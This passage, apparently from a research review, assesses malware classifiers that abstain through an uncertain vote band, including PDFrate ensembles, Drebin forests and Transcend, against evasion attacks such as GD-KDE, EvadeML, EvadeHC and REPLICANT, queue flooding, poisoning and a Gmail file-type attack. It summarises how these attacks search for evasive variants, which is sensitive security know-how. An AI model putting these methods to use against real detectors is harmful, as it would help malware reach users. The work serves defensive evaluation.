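| 5% | 100 | 2 | 100 | 99 |
| 7.5% | 99 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 98 | 93 | 99 | 92 |
| 12.5% | 98 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| 100% | 98 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Of the settings in the table, only 10% works for both attacks and ordinary files. At 5%, the ensemble stops nearly all the attacks but fails to clear 98 of the 100 benign files, so it is useless as a detector. At 12.5%, it handles ordinary files well but lets almost every attack through.

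Bagging the training data did not help. When each SVM was trained on all the features but only an eighth, a quarter or half of the files, the ensemble stopped none of the 200 attack files and detected only 86 to 92 of the ordinary malicious files. SVMs trained on random samples of the same collection probably learn similar boundaries, so a file deep on the benign side of one is also on the benign side of the others. Smutz and Stavrou caution that their training set may have lacked the variety needed for this kind of bagging to help.

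The next table gives the full results for the ensemble at 10% and for PDFrate's Contagio forest on the same kind of attack files.

| Classifier | Scenario | Benign (0–25%) | Uncertain (25–50%) | Uncertain (50–75%) | Malicious (75–100%) | Benign by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 SVMs | F | 3 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 SVMs | FT | 8 | 91 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
| Forest | F | 7 | 92 | 1 | 0 | 99 |
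| Forest | FT | 4 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 99 |

(For scenario F, three attack files pass here but only one does in the feature-bagging results. Smutz and Stavrou do not explain the difference.)

Feature bagging alone did not defeat the attack, since a majority vote of the 100 SVMs would have let 199 of the 200 files through. But it raised the files' share of malicious votes from near zero to above 25%, where they could fall in the abstention band. The forest's results are similar. Maiorca and colleagues cite this work as evidence that gradient descent can be very effective against PDF detectors under realistic conditions. That is true of a detector with a single threshold at 50%, but a three-way detector labels few of these files benign.

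However, the SVM ensemble sends more benign files to review. It labelled 7 of 100 benign files uncertain, compared with 1.6% for the Contagio forest and 0.46% for the University forest on campus traffic. The samples differ, and with only 100 files, the ensemble's true rate could be about 3% to 14%. Even at 3%, an operator would review 3,000 of every 100,000 benign files. The forest offers similar protection with less work, so the ensemble is more useful as evidence of what makes a split vote informative than as a detector.

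### Why small subsets require fuller mimicry

A single SVM adds up evidence from all the features, so a few extreme values can outweigh many signs of malware. Suppose a classifier has 20 features and a malicious file scores +0.5 on each, for a total of 10. If the attacker changes five features to score −3 each, the total drops to −7.5, well into the benign range, although the other 15 features still indicate malware.

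Now suppose each SVM uses a random subset of the features and, for simplicity, the scores stay the same. An SVM then votes malicious only if its subset contains none of the five altered features, because any one of them outweighs several unaltered features.

| Features per SVM | Vote share of the disguised file |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 5 | 19% |

With two features per SVM, the attacker would have to alter 10 of the 20 features to push the vote share below 25%. With five per SVM, altering five would be enough, and against a single SVM with all 20 features, altering three would be enough. Smutz and Stavrou give the same explanation, that a set of classifiers that each use a few features seems to require mimicry across more of the feature set. However, each SVM also has less information about ordinary files, which is why the ensemble does worse on benign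 documents when the subsets get too small.

The example also suggests why the real ensemble failed so abruptly between 10% and 12.5%. One more feature per SVM lowers the disguised file's vote share from 28% to 19%, across the edge of the band. Šrndić and Laskov found that GD-KDE changed the same 45 or so features in nearly every file, so the attack files probably have similar vote shares and would cross the edge together.

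This makes the setting hard to choose in practice. In their 2015 report, Smutz and Stavrou call the 10% ensemble "optimal", but they could identify it only because they had the attack files. An operator judging by ordinary files alone would have preferred 12.5%, which is slightly more accurate on benign documents, or a single SVM with every feature, which is more accurate still. Both let almost every attack through. The counts of 3 and 8 files that pass are also somewhat optimistic, because Smutz and Stavrou report them for the same attacks they used to compare settings.

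### Does an ensemble have a boundary to attack?

Smutz and Stavrou conclude that feature bagging makes a GD-KDE attack infeasible because there is "no longer a single predictable decision boundary to attack". They make a similar argument about forests, whose boundaries they call extremely complex and stochastic. But only the training is random. Once the operator has trained the ensemble, the same file always gets the same votes, and the files with a vote share of exactly 25% form a boundary like any other, though a more complicated one.

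Their experiment did not test whether an attacker could find it, because Mimicus had tuned the files against one SVM with all the features. Tuning them against an ensemble of SVMs takes little new mathematics. The vote count changes in jumps, but the average of the 100 underlying scores is smooth, and its gradient is the average of the 100 gradients. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested in 2013 that attackers could improve their surrogates with much the same kind of ensemble, by training several classifiers with bagging or the random subspace method (another name for feature bagging) and averaging the outputs.

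An attacker would not know which features each SVM had drawn, but could train a copy of the ensemble with new random subsets. If the attacker has the right training data and a random SVM has a 25% chance of voting a file malicious, the share of malicious votes would typically differ by about six percentage points between two ensembles of 100 SVMs. Lowering the file's share to 10% on a large copy would leave a comfortable margin.

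It is less clear whether the attacker could get that far. If each SVM used 10% of the features, it would have on average about seven of the 68 that Mimicus can change, so the attacker could influence nearly all of the SVMs. Changes to those seven would still have to outweigh the features that the attacker can't change, and nobody has reported an experiment that settles whether they would for PDFrate.

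*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) models the problem as a game in which the defender picks a classifier from a set and the attacker picks a limited change to the input. It shows how to compute attacks that are provably optimal against the whole set. Evading a three-way detector is easier in one respect, because the attacker has to fool only a little over three quarters of the classifiers and can ignore those hardest to fool.

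### Attacks on forests without a slope

For forests, Kantchelian and colleagues had published a direct attack a few months before Smutz and Stavrou's 2016 paper. It turns the forest into a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist. The program has a yes-or-no variable for every test in the trees and another variable for every leaf. Its constraints do three things:

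- They keep the tests consistent. For example, a file with fewer than three fonts also has fewer than five.
- They make each tree end in the one leaf that its tests lead to.
- They require the sum of the leaves' predictions to cross the detector's threshold.

The solver then finds the smallest change to the features that satisfies all these constraints. To get past an uncertain band, the attacker would only need to change the threshold in the last constraint from half the votes to a quarter.

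Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an evasion is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, but they could still solve the problem for typical models. They trained several classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s and measured how much each of 100 images had to change before a classifier got it wrong. A forest of 80 trees misclassified only 0.20% of ordinary test images, yet the forest and a boosted tree model (which adds up the outputs of trees trained in sequence) could be evaded with the smallest changes on all four measures of distance. An SVM with a nonlinear kernel seemed the hardest to evade. The comparison may overstate the SVM's robustness, because the solver found the smallest possible change for the trees, while gradient descent on the SVM may have missed smaller ones.

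Complexity is therefore a weak defence, and faster attacks followed. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes a file's position by the leaf it reaches in each tree. Its search repeatedly moves to a combination of leaves that differs in one leaf. On models with up to hundreds of trees, it ran up to thousands of times faster than the exact method.

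Another option is to train a copy of the forest that has gradients. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) trains a small neural network to reproduce the output probabilities of a malware-detecting ensemble that includes a random forest, then uses the network's gradients for the attack. Mimicus's SVM learned only from files labelled malicious or benign. The probabilities also teach this network where the ensemble is unsure, which an attacker needs to know to get past an uncertain band.

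Attackers can also do without gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compares three attacks on forests trained to detect phishing pages and malicious network traffic. The first estimates the slope from small test changes, the second tries random changes and keeps those that help, and the third uses only the final verdicts. The table gives accuracy averaged over limits on the changes from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature.

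| Data | No attack | Estimated slope | Random search | Verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 97.7% | 91.5% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 96.4% | 80.6% | 18.4% | 84.4% |
| Traffic from connected devices | 99.8% | 67.9% | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Encrypted traffic | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.2% | 61.9% |

Random search did the most damage on all four datasets, with only 150 queries per attempt. The difference between attacks was larger for boosted trees. On the phishing data, the estimated-slope attack left their accuracy at 98.0%, almost the same as without an attack, while random search cut it to 36.2%. Testing with only the estimated-slope attack would have made the model seem nearly invulnerable, much as neural networks had seemed in 2013. These figures don't show how a three-way malware detector would fare, because Rajhans and Khawarev used a single threshold and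 let the attacks change features in ways that real network traffic might not allow.

There is some evidence that feature subsets help even when the attack targets the ensemble directly. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues trained ten classifiers on different feature subsets, added noise to the training data and used a random selection of the classifiers to answer each query. Their attack, which queried the finished ensemble, succeeded 32.49% of the time, compared with 100% against a single SVM. Using all the classifiers for every query raised the success rate only to 35.63%, but leaving out feature selection raised it to 51.45%, so feature selection mattered more than the random choice of classifiers. The test used 600 artificial data points with ten features and one kind of attack, and the ensemble could not abstain.

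PDFrate's interdependent features would remain an obstacle. Kantchelian and colleagues show that their program can include rules about which features may occur together, so an attacker could encode some of the dependencies. The attacker would still have to turn the solver's answer into a working PDF.

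## Automated search for PDF variants that the detector calls benign

An attacker who calculates which features would fool PDFrate must still build a working PDF that has them. An automated search avoids this problem by changing a real malicious file and checking that each version still works. Xu and colleagues built such a tool, EvadeML, and obtained benign verdicts for variants of all 500 malicious PDFs in their test. Their detector had a single threshold at 50%, so later tests with lower thresholds better indicate how an uncertain band would perform.

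### How EvadeML searches

EvadeML treats a PDF as a tree of objects. It copies a malicious file many times and randomly deletes, replaces or inserts objects in each copy, taking the new objects from benign PDFs. The detector scores every variant. A sandbox also opens each one in a PDF reader and checks whether it still tries to contact the same internet addresses as the original. If it does, the variant's fitness is

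fitness = 0.5 − v

where v is the vote share as a fraction. Variants that no longer work get the lowest possible fitness, and EvadeML replaces them with working files. It then makes further changes to the fittest variants, and stops when one has a positive fitness, meaning that it works and fewer than half of the trees vote malicious.

Xu and colleagues ran the search on the copy of PDFrate that Šrndić and Laskov built, which uses the same training files but only the 135 documented features. The search took just under six days on one desktop computer for all 500 files, or about 16 minutes per file, and the sandbox accounted for more than 90% of that time.

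Inserting a single page from a benign document was enough to make the detector call 155 of the 500 files benign. The search needed at most 45 changes for 400 files and between 48 and 354 for the other 100. The files that needed more changes mostly started with higher vote shares.

The search also found changes that Mimicus could not make. Of the 16,985 evasive variants the search produced, 10,728 had fewer JavaScript markers than the original file. The targeted version of Acrobat Reader ran the scripts without the marker, so the malware did not need a feature that had seemed essential.

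### From 99.8% to 43%

In one example from Xu and colleagues, the original file had a vote share of 99.8%, one page and no fonts. After EvadeML inserted pages from a benign document, the file had 68 pages, 70 fonts and a vote share of 43%. That is low enough to evade a 50% threshold, but it falls inside an uncertain band from 25% to 75%, so the evasion is weak against a detector that uses that band.

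EvadeML stops at the first working file that scores below 50%, so its result of 500 out of 500 doesn't show how many files a three-way detector would have called benign. Measuring that would require lowering the search's target to 25%, the band's lower edge.

The EvadeML team ran such a test. The slides for the 2016 conference talk by Xu and colleagues include a plot titled "Evaded PDFrate with Adjusted Threshold". In a later talk, *Classifiers Under Attack* (2017), Evans credits Smutz and Stavrou with the idea of adjusting the threshold. The slides for *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, Xu and Qi, 2017) give the lower threshold as 25% and plot the variants found at that threshold alongside those found at 50%.

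These slides show that the search can find working malware below the usual band, but they don't report how many of the 500 files it did this for or how many queries it took.

### Searching with only "accept" or "reject"

EvadeML needs the detector's score. Smutz and Stavrou advised operators to hide it, and Xu and colleagues thought that hiding it might make their search infeasible. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) presented EvadeHC, a search that uses only the detector's decision to accept or reject a file.

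In place of the missing score, EvadeHC counts how many random changes it takes before the detector accepts a malicious PDF and how many before the malware stops working. If the detector accepts the file after three changes and the malware breaks after five, the version with three changes still works and evades the detector. Usually the malware breaks first. For one file that Dang and colleagues tested against Hidost, it broke after an average of 42 changes, while acceptance took 60. EvadeHC tries many random sequences of changes, keeps the versions with the smallest gap between the two counts, and continues from those.

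At the ordinary thresholds, this search evaded both PDFrate and Hidost with all 500 files from the EvadeML study. Dang and colleagues had retrained both detectors without those files, so the detectors could not have memorised them.

They then lowered PDFrate's threshold and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. For comparison, they ran EvadeML, which still had access to the scores, and a simpler random search. The table matches each threshold with the symmetrical band that has the same lower edge. The last column gives the share of benign campus documents that Smutz and Stavrou found in each band with the University classifier. That classifier was trained on different files, so the column is only a rough guide to the share of benign documents that would fall in each band here.

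| Threshold | Equivalent band | EvadeHC | EvadeML | Random search | Benign documents uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45–55% | 100% | 100% | 91% | 0.06% |
| 40% | 40–60% | 67% | 52% | 38% | 0.15% |
| 35% | 35–65% | 35% | 26% | 5% | 0.26% |

An uncertain band from 35% to 65% would have kept about two thirds of the files from being called benign. But EvadeHC got every file below 45%, so all of them could still have reached the uncertain band. The benefit therefore depends on the reviews of uncertain files, as it did with Mimicus.

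Surprisingly, EvadeHC did better than EvadeML, which could see the detector's scores. Dang and colleagues suggest that EvadeHC's two counts carry more information than the scores because they also reflect how close a file is to breaking. However, the comparison put EvadeML at some disadvantage, because Dang and colleagues turned off its reuse of successful changes from one file on the next, which was part of the original study.

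EvadeHC was not tested at a threshold of 25%. Its success rate fell by about a third of the files at each step, and a straight line through the three results would reach almost zero at 30%. Relying on that line would be risky, because the EvadeML team found variants at 25%. The cap of 2,500 queries may also explain many of the failures. An attacker with a private copy of the detector has no such cap and can run the search for weeks.

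Dang and colleagues recommend further work on stricter thresholds, and cite PDFrate's developers, who say that moving the threshold anywhere between 20% and 80% hardly affects accuracy. This is true, but it is misleading about the workload false alarms create. On the campus traffic, a single threshold at 25% would have more than tripled the false alarms while still classifying 99.5% of benign files correctly.

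### Making the search more difficult

Hiding the score is still sensible, but EvadeHC shows that it isn't enough. Evans classed hiding the classifier as "security through obscurity". An operator with a three-way detector also has to decide whether to reveal the third verdict. If a sender can tell that an email is waiting for review, perhaps because it arrives an hour late, the search can use the delay as an extra signal that a malicious file is getting closer to a benign verdict. Holding back uncertain and malicious files in the same way, at least at first, would conceal that signal.

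Dang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having the detector randomly reverse some of its verdicts on files very close to the threshold. This would affect few ordinary files, since most have vote shares near 0% or 100%. An attacker could probably average out the noise by submitting the same file several times, unless the detector always gave identical files the same answer.

Another of their untested suggestions is a detector that keeps a record of the files it has checked. EvadeHC typically needed hundreds of queries to find an evasive file, and the queried files resemble one another because they all derive from the same malware. A three-way detector has an advantage here because many of the intermediate versions should land in the review queue as the search pushes a file's score from near 100% towards 25%. A reviewer who finds the same script in 40 slightly different documents has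 good reason to suspect that someone is probing the detector.

This only helps if the attacker searches on the operator's own system. Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker can test files without the operator noticing, for example on an offline copy. The copy may not have to be of the same detector. When they ran the variants that EvadeML had found for Hidost on PDFrate, the variants for 388 of the 500 files evaded it too, without any earlier queries to PDFrate. Variants found for PDFrate evaded Hidost for only two files. Hidost's features describe how the objects in a document are arranged, and changing that arrangement also changes many of the counts that PDFrate uses. These results again use a threshold of 50%, so some of the 388 may have evaded PDFrate only narrowly.

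### Attacks that learn from earlier files

EvadeHC starts almost from scratch with every file. *REPLICANT*, by McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), instead trains an attack on a surrogate, where it can practise freely. The attack uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for successful evasions and penalties for wasted steps, to learn a general policy for choosing the next change and deciding when to submit the file. It then applies this policy to malware that was not used in training.

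The tests used Android apps, modified by adding pieces of code from benign apps. The target returned only "benign" or "malicious", and the attack was limited to 20 queries per app. McFadden and colleagues tried 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, which could differ in algorithm, features and training period.

| Attack | Surrogate of the same type as the target | All combinations |
|---|---|---|
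| REPLICANT | 96.6% | 78.8% |
| Best earlier attack designed for Android | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| Random choices | 62.6% | 59.4% |

When the surrogate was of the same type as the target, REPLICANT needed an average of 3.6 queries, and it succeeded 93.3% of the time against random forests. A limit of 20 queries would therefore have given these detectors little protection. McFadden and colleagues also adapted five attacks from research on Windows malware, and the best of these came within 5.6 points of REPLICANT over all combinations. Choosing changes at random (last row of the table) already worked for more than half of the apps. Much of the success therefore came from the available changes rather than from the learning.

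Each attempt ended at the first benign verdict, and none of the seven types of detector could abstain, so, as with EvadeML, the success rates don't show how many apps would have passed a detector with an uncertain band. An attacker who knew about the band could train the policy on a surrogate that calls everything above 25% malicious, but McFadden and colleagues did not try this. They also calculated how each change would affect an app's features instead of building and running every altered app, so the evidence that the malware still works is less direct than in the PDF studies.

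Their results are more informative about retraining. In one test, the detectors received labels each month for the 400 apps they were least certain about, much as an operator might label a review queue. The table gives averages over three years. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, and higher is better.

| Training | F1 score on ordinary apps | REPLICANT's success rate |
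|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 93.9% |
| Uncertain apps added each month | 49.8 | 88.5% |
| Uncertain apps and new evasive apps added each month | 49.0 | 0.8% |

Labelling uncertain apps kept the detectors much more accurate as malware changed. It barely slowed the attack, because the labelled apps came from ordinary traffic and none were evasive. The detectors in the last row had also trained on evasive apps from the start. Their 0.8% is probably too optimistic, since the attack never adapted the policy it had learned at the beginning to the hardened detectors.

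This kind of hardening can be fragile. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on evasive apps made with half of the available changes. An attacker with full access to the detector succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half, and 91.3% of the time when allowed to use all the changes.

### Flooding the queue and poisoning the training data

With a third verdict, attackers could also send so many files with split votes that the reviewers cannot keep up. This should be much easier than evasion because the files only have to look ambiguous. They don't need to contain working malware, so the attacker can skip the sandbox, which was by far the slowest part of EvadeML's search.

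Suppose a campus network normally sends 76 benign PDFs to review each day, as in the earlier estimate, and an attacker adds 1,000 more. At 15 minutes per file, human analysts would need 269 hours to review one day's queue. A sandbox would be faster, since the desktop computer that Xu and colleagues used could test 1,000 files an hour by running 16 virtual machines at once.

But a sandbox can miss malware. Xu and colleagues began with 9,688 malicious PDFs whose code contained network requests, and their sandbox detected network activity from only 1,414. They attribute this to the imperfect simulated network and to malware that may recognise a sandbox. The sandbox also ran only one version of Acrobat Reader, while some of the malware targeted other software. If an analyst has to check the files on which the sandbox finds nothing, flooding becomes a problem again.

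The operator might respond by narrowing the band, which follows from the cost formulas in Yao's theory when the cost of a review rises. In the earlier example, raising that cost from 1 to 5 moves the upper threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 and the lower one from 0.01 to 0.05. A file that would have gone to review could then pass as benign, which may be why the attacker sent the flood.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead sends files that will make the detector worse once the operator retrains on them. The risk is greatest when the detector supplies the labels, as in the spam-blog method of Chinavle and colleagues. EvadeML's example file had 43% malicious votes, so a majority vote would label it benign, and retraining on that label would train the trees to accept similar malware. Xu and colleagues warn about this danger but did not test it. The EvadeHC and REPLICANT experiments did not test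 deliberate poisoning or flooding either.

Having a person label the files removes the most obvious form of poisoning, but retraining on correctly labelled files can also harm a detector. Evans and colleagues retrained a random-forest version of Hidost on the evasive files that EvadeML had found for it, all correctly labelled malicious. They then repeated the search on the new classifier and retrained it again. The false positive rates below come from a detector without an uncertain verdict.

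| Classifier | Benign PDFs that supplied objects for the attack | Benign PDFs from Contagio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained once | 78% | 30% |
| Retrained twice | 85% | 53% |

This is probably because evasive files contain a lot of material from benign documents. When the classifier learns that these files are malicious, it also learns to treat the harmless parts as signs of malware. Including the attacker's benign files in the training data helped a great deal. Evans reports that this version had a false positive rate of 7%, and that the search evaded it with 11% of the files. A 7% rate would still mean 7,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless documents.

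The attacks in this experiment were not intended to cause false positives. An attacker with that goal could fill the review queue with malware containing pieces of, for example, the organisation's own invoice template. Analysts would correctly label these files as malicious, and a classifier retrained on them could then flag real invoices. Operators can reduce this risk by including many ordinary local documents each time they retrain and testing the new classifier on benign files before deploying it.

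### Gmail and the model that routes files

An attacker can also try to keep a file away from the classifier that would recognise it. Running the most thorough scanner on every email attachment would be too slow, so large services scan in stages. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gmail first checks attachments for known malware, then identifies each file's type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One tool Gmail uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file.

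Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika instead of the scanners. In files of seven common formats, they changed bytes that don't affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for a Windows program, the wrong scanner may examine it. Even a PDF detector with a perfectly chosen uncertain band would not help then, because its classifiers would never vote on the file.

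The 90% success rate is against Magika, and getting malware through Gmail was harder. Nasr and colleagues demonstrated the full attack with one PDF, which Gmail delivered to another of their accounts. They had picked a file that popular antivirus products did not detect, and they also had to fool older tools that identify file types. They removed the ".pdf" extension because Gmail seemed to send any file with that extension to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, but on other systems the recipient might have had to restore the extension first.

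(Gmail had been a target before. In 2017, Evans reported that 179 of 380 malicious PDFs got past its scanner after some simple alterations.)

A router could also abstain, by sending a file to several scanners when the file's type is uncertain. The results from Nasr and colleagues don't show how well this would work, because every wrong answer from Magika counts as a successful attack, however low its confidence.

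The attack was so effective partly because Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version. An attacker could therefore calculate the changes offline and send only the finished file. Retraining Magika and keeping the new version private reduced the attack's success rate with 10 changed bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers could recover most of the loss by training many surrogate models of their own. Training Magika on altered files made it less accurate on ordinary ones.

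Google eventually deployed a version that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network processes them. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 surrogates and could change 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The key does not stop attackers who can query the deployed system itself. Nasr and colleagues found that these attackers succeeded more often than those who relied on surrogates.

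## Android malware from families absent from training

Evasion attacks take effort, but malware can also get past a detector simply because it is new. Smutz and Stavrou tested whether the uncertain verdict helps in that case too. They trained random forests on Android apps, leaving out one malware family at a time, and counted how the trees voted on the missing family. (A family is a group of malicious programs that share much of their code.)

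### Withholding one family at a time

The apps came from the Drebin collection, on which Jerbi and colleagues later tested their three-way detector. Arp and colleagues used these apps to build a detector, also called Drebin. It turns permissions, API calls, web addresses and other text strings into more than 500,000 yes-or-no features and classifies apps with a linear SVM.

Smutz and Stavrou replaced the SVM with a forest of 1,000 trees and cut the features to 891. They kept all the permissions and API calls, but kept the names developers make up for parts of an app only if those names occurred more than 100 times. They dropped individual web addresses, which change quickly.

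The two detectors performed similarly on malware from families seen in training. With a majority vote, the forest detected 92.3% at a false positive rate of 1.06%, compared with nearly 94% at 1% for the SVM. Both did worse on the withheld families. The averages in the table weight every family equally, regardless of size.

| Withheld families | Forest: malicious | Forest: uncertain | Forest: either | SVM: malicious |
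|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 8.2% | 75.2% | 83.4% | 50.6% |
| All except P, Q and R | not given | not given | 89.7% | 53.2% |

For most families, the trees' votes split as Smutz and Stavrou expected. Family P was an exception because it resembles other malware so closely that the forest could recognize it without training on examples of it. If the forest classified nearly all of P as malicious, P accounts for about 5 of the 8.2 points in the table, and the forest classified only about 3% of samples from the other families as malicious.

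The forest mostly classified families Q and R as benign. Arp and colleagues had already found that Drebin's features can't reliably detect R, so the trees' votes differed little. The result for Q is more troubling because the features are good enough to detect it when the training data includes examples, but without them most of the trees wrongly vote benign. If the forest flagged all of P, the averages imply that it flagged only about a fifth of the apps in Q and R. The forest can therefore confidently classify an unfamiliar malicious app as benign even when nobody has tried to disguise it.

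### The cost of catching more

The forest's 83.4% counts every app marked as uncertain as caught, and the forest also marked many harmless apps as uncertain. The next table gives its verdicts on ordinary apps, with malware from families in its training data.

| Agreement threshold | Benign apps uncertain | Benign apps called malicious | Malware uncertain | Malware called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
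| 30% | 2.03% | 0.52% | 8.71% | 86.85% |
| 40% | 3.08% | 0.43% | 11.23% | 84.99% |
| 50% | 4.53% | 0.35% | 14.90% | 81.95% |

At the 50% threshold used for the withheld families, the forest flagged 4.88% of benign apps as uncertain or malicious, almost five times the SVM's 1%. Some of its advantage on new malware must therefore come from flagging more apps of every kind. If only apps labeled malicious count as flagged, the forest detected 8.2% of the new malware at a false positive rate of 0.35%, which is also too far from the SVM's 1% for a direct comparison.

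A fairer test would lower the SVM's threshold until it also flagged 4.88% of benign apps. Another would compare the SVM with the forest's majority vote, since both have false positive rates of about 1%. Smutz and Stavrou's averages cover neither comparison, so they don't show that disagreement among trees is a better way to recognise new malware than an SVM with a lower threshold.

The review queue would also be large. *DRMD* cites estimates that Google Play receives up to 10,000 apps a day and that an average company can manually review 80 files a day. Among 10,000 benign apps, the forest would mark about 450 as uncertain. This uncertain rate is about ten times that of PDFrate's University classifier on campus PDFs.

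Withholding a family also tests a milder change than the one that happens over time, because the benign apps and the other 19 families still came from the same period as the training data. In practice, those change too as new families appear.

### Measuring strangeness with p-values

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to recognise an ageing classifier before its mistakes become obvious. The method compares each new app with known apps from the class the classifier assigned it, and rejects the classification if the app looks unusual for that class.

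The comparison starts with a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less an app resembles a class. For an SVM, it can be the negated distance from the hyperplane, so that apps closer to the boundary score higher. For a random forest, it can be the share of trees that vote against the class.

A new app's p-value for a class is the share of known apps in that class that are at least as strange as the new app. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, derives two measures from it. Credibility is the p-value for the class the classifier assigned. Confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

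Take an invented forest with ten benign and ten malicious calibration apps, which the operator keeps for comparison:

- The benign apps have vote shares of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 30%.
- The malicious apps have vote shares of 40, 70, 85, 90, 95, 97, 98, 99, 100 and 100%.

A new app with a vote share of 8% gets a benign verdict. Two of the ten benign apps have a vote share of at least 8%, so the verdict's credibility is 0.2. No malicious app has a vote share as low as 8%, so the new app's p-value for the malicious class is 0 and the verdict's confidence is 1.

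| Vote share of new app | Benign p-value | Malicious p-value | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 8% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 45% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The third app is strange for both classes, so it has high confidence even though its vote is nearly tied. Credibility is therefore the main signal for rejection.

Each class has its own credibility threshold. The operator tries many combinations of thresholds on calibration apps with known labels and picks the one that gives the best results on the remaining verdicts without rejecting too many. If the benign threshold in the example is 0.25, the detector rejects the app at 8%, which an uncertain band from 25% to 75% would have let through.

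A vote share measures how much the trees agree, while a p-value measures how normal that level of agreement is for the class. An 8% share of malicious votes is low, but it is unusual for a benign app if most get less than 5%. When the nonconformity measure is the vote itself, the p-value adds no information about the app. The threshold of 0.25 means that the detector accepts benign verdicts up to a malicious vote share of 6%. Calibration sets this lower edge of the uncertain band, and the malicious threshold sets the upper edge. A different measure, such as an app's distance from the centre of its class, could identify unusual apps that vote shares don't reveal.

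### Transcend on newer apps

Jordaney trained the Drebin SVM on apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 9,000 apps from another collection, Marvin, which covers 2010 to 2014. Half of the test apps were malicious.

| | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious apps called malicious | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| Malicious apps called benign | 2,890 | 504 |
| Malicious apps rejected | 0 | 2,386 |
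| Benign apps called benign | 4,498 | 4,257 |
| Benign apps called malicious | 2 | 2 |
| Benign apps rejected | 0 | 241 |

The detection rate rose from 36% to 76%, but only because the second figure leaves out the rejected apps. The SVM detected the same 1,610 malicious apps in both cases. The benefit was that 2,386 malicious apps went to review instead of passing as benign. In total, 2,627 apps went to review, 29% of all the apps, and 91% of them were malicious. Malware is rare on most networks, and the method rejected 5.4% of harmless apps, so harmless apps would make up most of the review queue there.

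Jordaney then added the rejected apps to the training data with their correct labels and tested the SVM on 9,000 other Marvin apps. It detected 94% of the malware without rejecting anything, although false positives rose from 2 to 87 among 4,500 benign apps.

Jordaney also argues that p-values identify drifting apps better than an SVM's probabilities do. In one comparison, he set each threshold at the first quartile of the scores of correctly classified apps. The detector kept 40% of the malicious apps and classified 90% of those correctly when it used p-values, but kept only 12% and classified 67% of those correctly when it used probabilities.

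Most of that difference seems to come from the threshold for malicious verdicts. Going by the percentages, both methods let through about the same number of malicious apps as benign, 170 with p-values and 174 with probabilities. But the p-value method kept all 1,610 correct malicious verdicts, while the probability method kept about 346. Both scores rise with an app's distance from the same hyperplane, so they should rank the apps in each predicted class in the same order. The p-values produced a better threshold for malicious verdicts, but this comparison doesn't show that they are better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

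### Four years of gradual drift

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transcending TRANSCEND* that the first test was too easy because it combined two collections, Drebin and Marvin. The malicious apps in the two collections differed much more than apps from successive years normally would, which made drifting apps easier to recognise. The team repeated the experiment with 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from a single source, AndroZoo. They trained and calibrated the Drebin SVM on apps from 2014 and tested it on each month from 2015 to 2018.

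The original version of the method retrains the classifier once for every training app, which would take an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on this data. The improved framework, Transcendent, makes the method practical by offering versions that need less computation. The simplest sets aside part of the training data for calibration and took 11.5 hours of processor time. Another splits the data into ten parts, calibrates on each part in turn and accepts a verdict only if a majority of the ten resulting evaluators accept it. An operator can require a larger majority at any time, but more verdicts will then be rejected.

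Barbero and colleagues chose thresholds that rejected less than 15% of the calibration apps. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 48 test months.

| Apps scored | One calibration set | Ten evaluators voting |
|---|---|---|
| All apps, without rejection | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Kept apps, using credibility | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Rejected apps, using credibility | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Kept apps, using probabilities | 0.39 | 0.53 |
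| Rejected apps, using probabilities | 0.43 | 0.41 |

Credibility separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones far better than probabilities did. With one calibration set, the F1 score on apps that were not rejected stayed above 0.8 for two years, while the SVM without rejection deteriorated badly within one year. Adding a confidence threshold raised the average for the version with one calibration set from 0.76 to 0.89 but hardly changed the average for the version with ten evaluators.

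The rejection rate started near 15% and rose each year. On average, the detector rejected about 26 apps a day, roughly a fifth of the apps in the test. An operator who needs fewer rejected apps to review can choose thresholds that minimise rejections instead. Barbero and colleagues did this while requiring an F1 score of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. Rejections then stayed below 10%, but the detector accepted more wrong verdicts as the apps changed.

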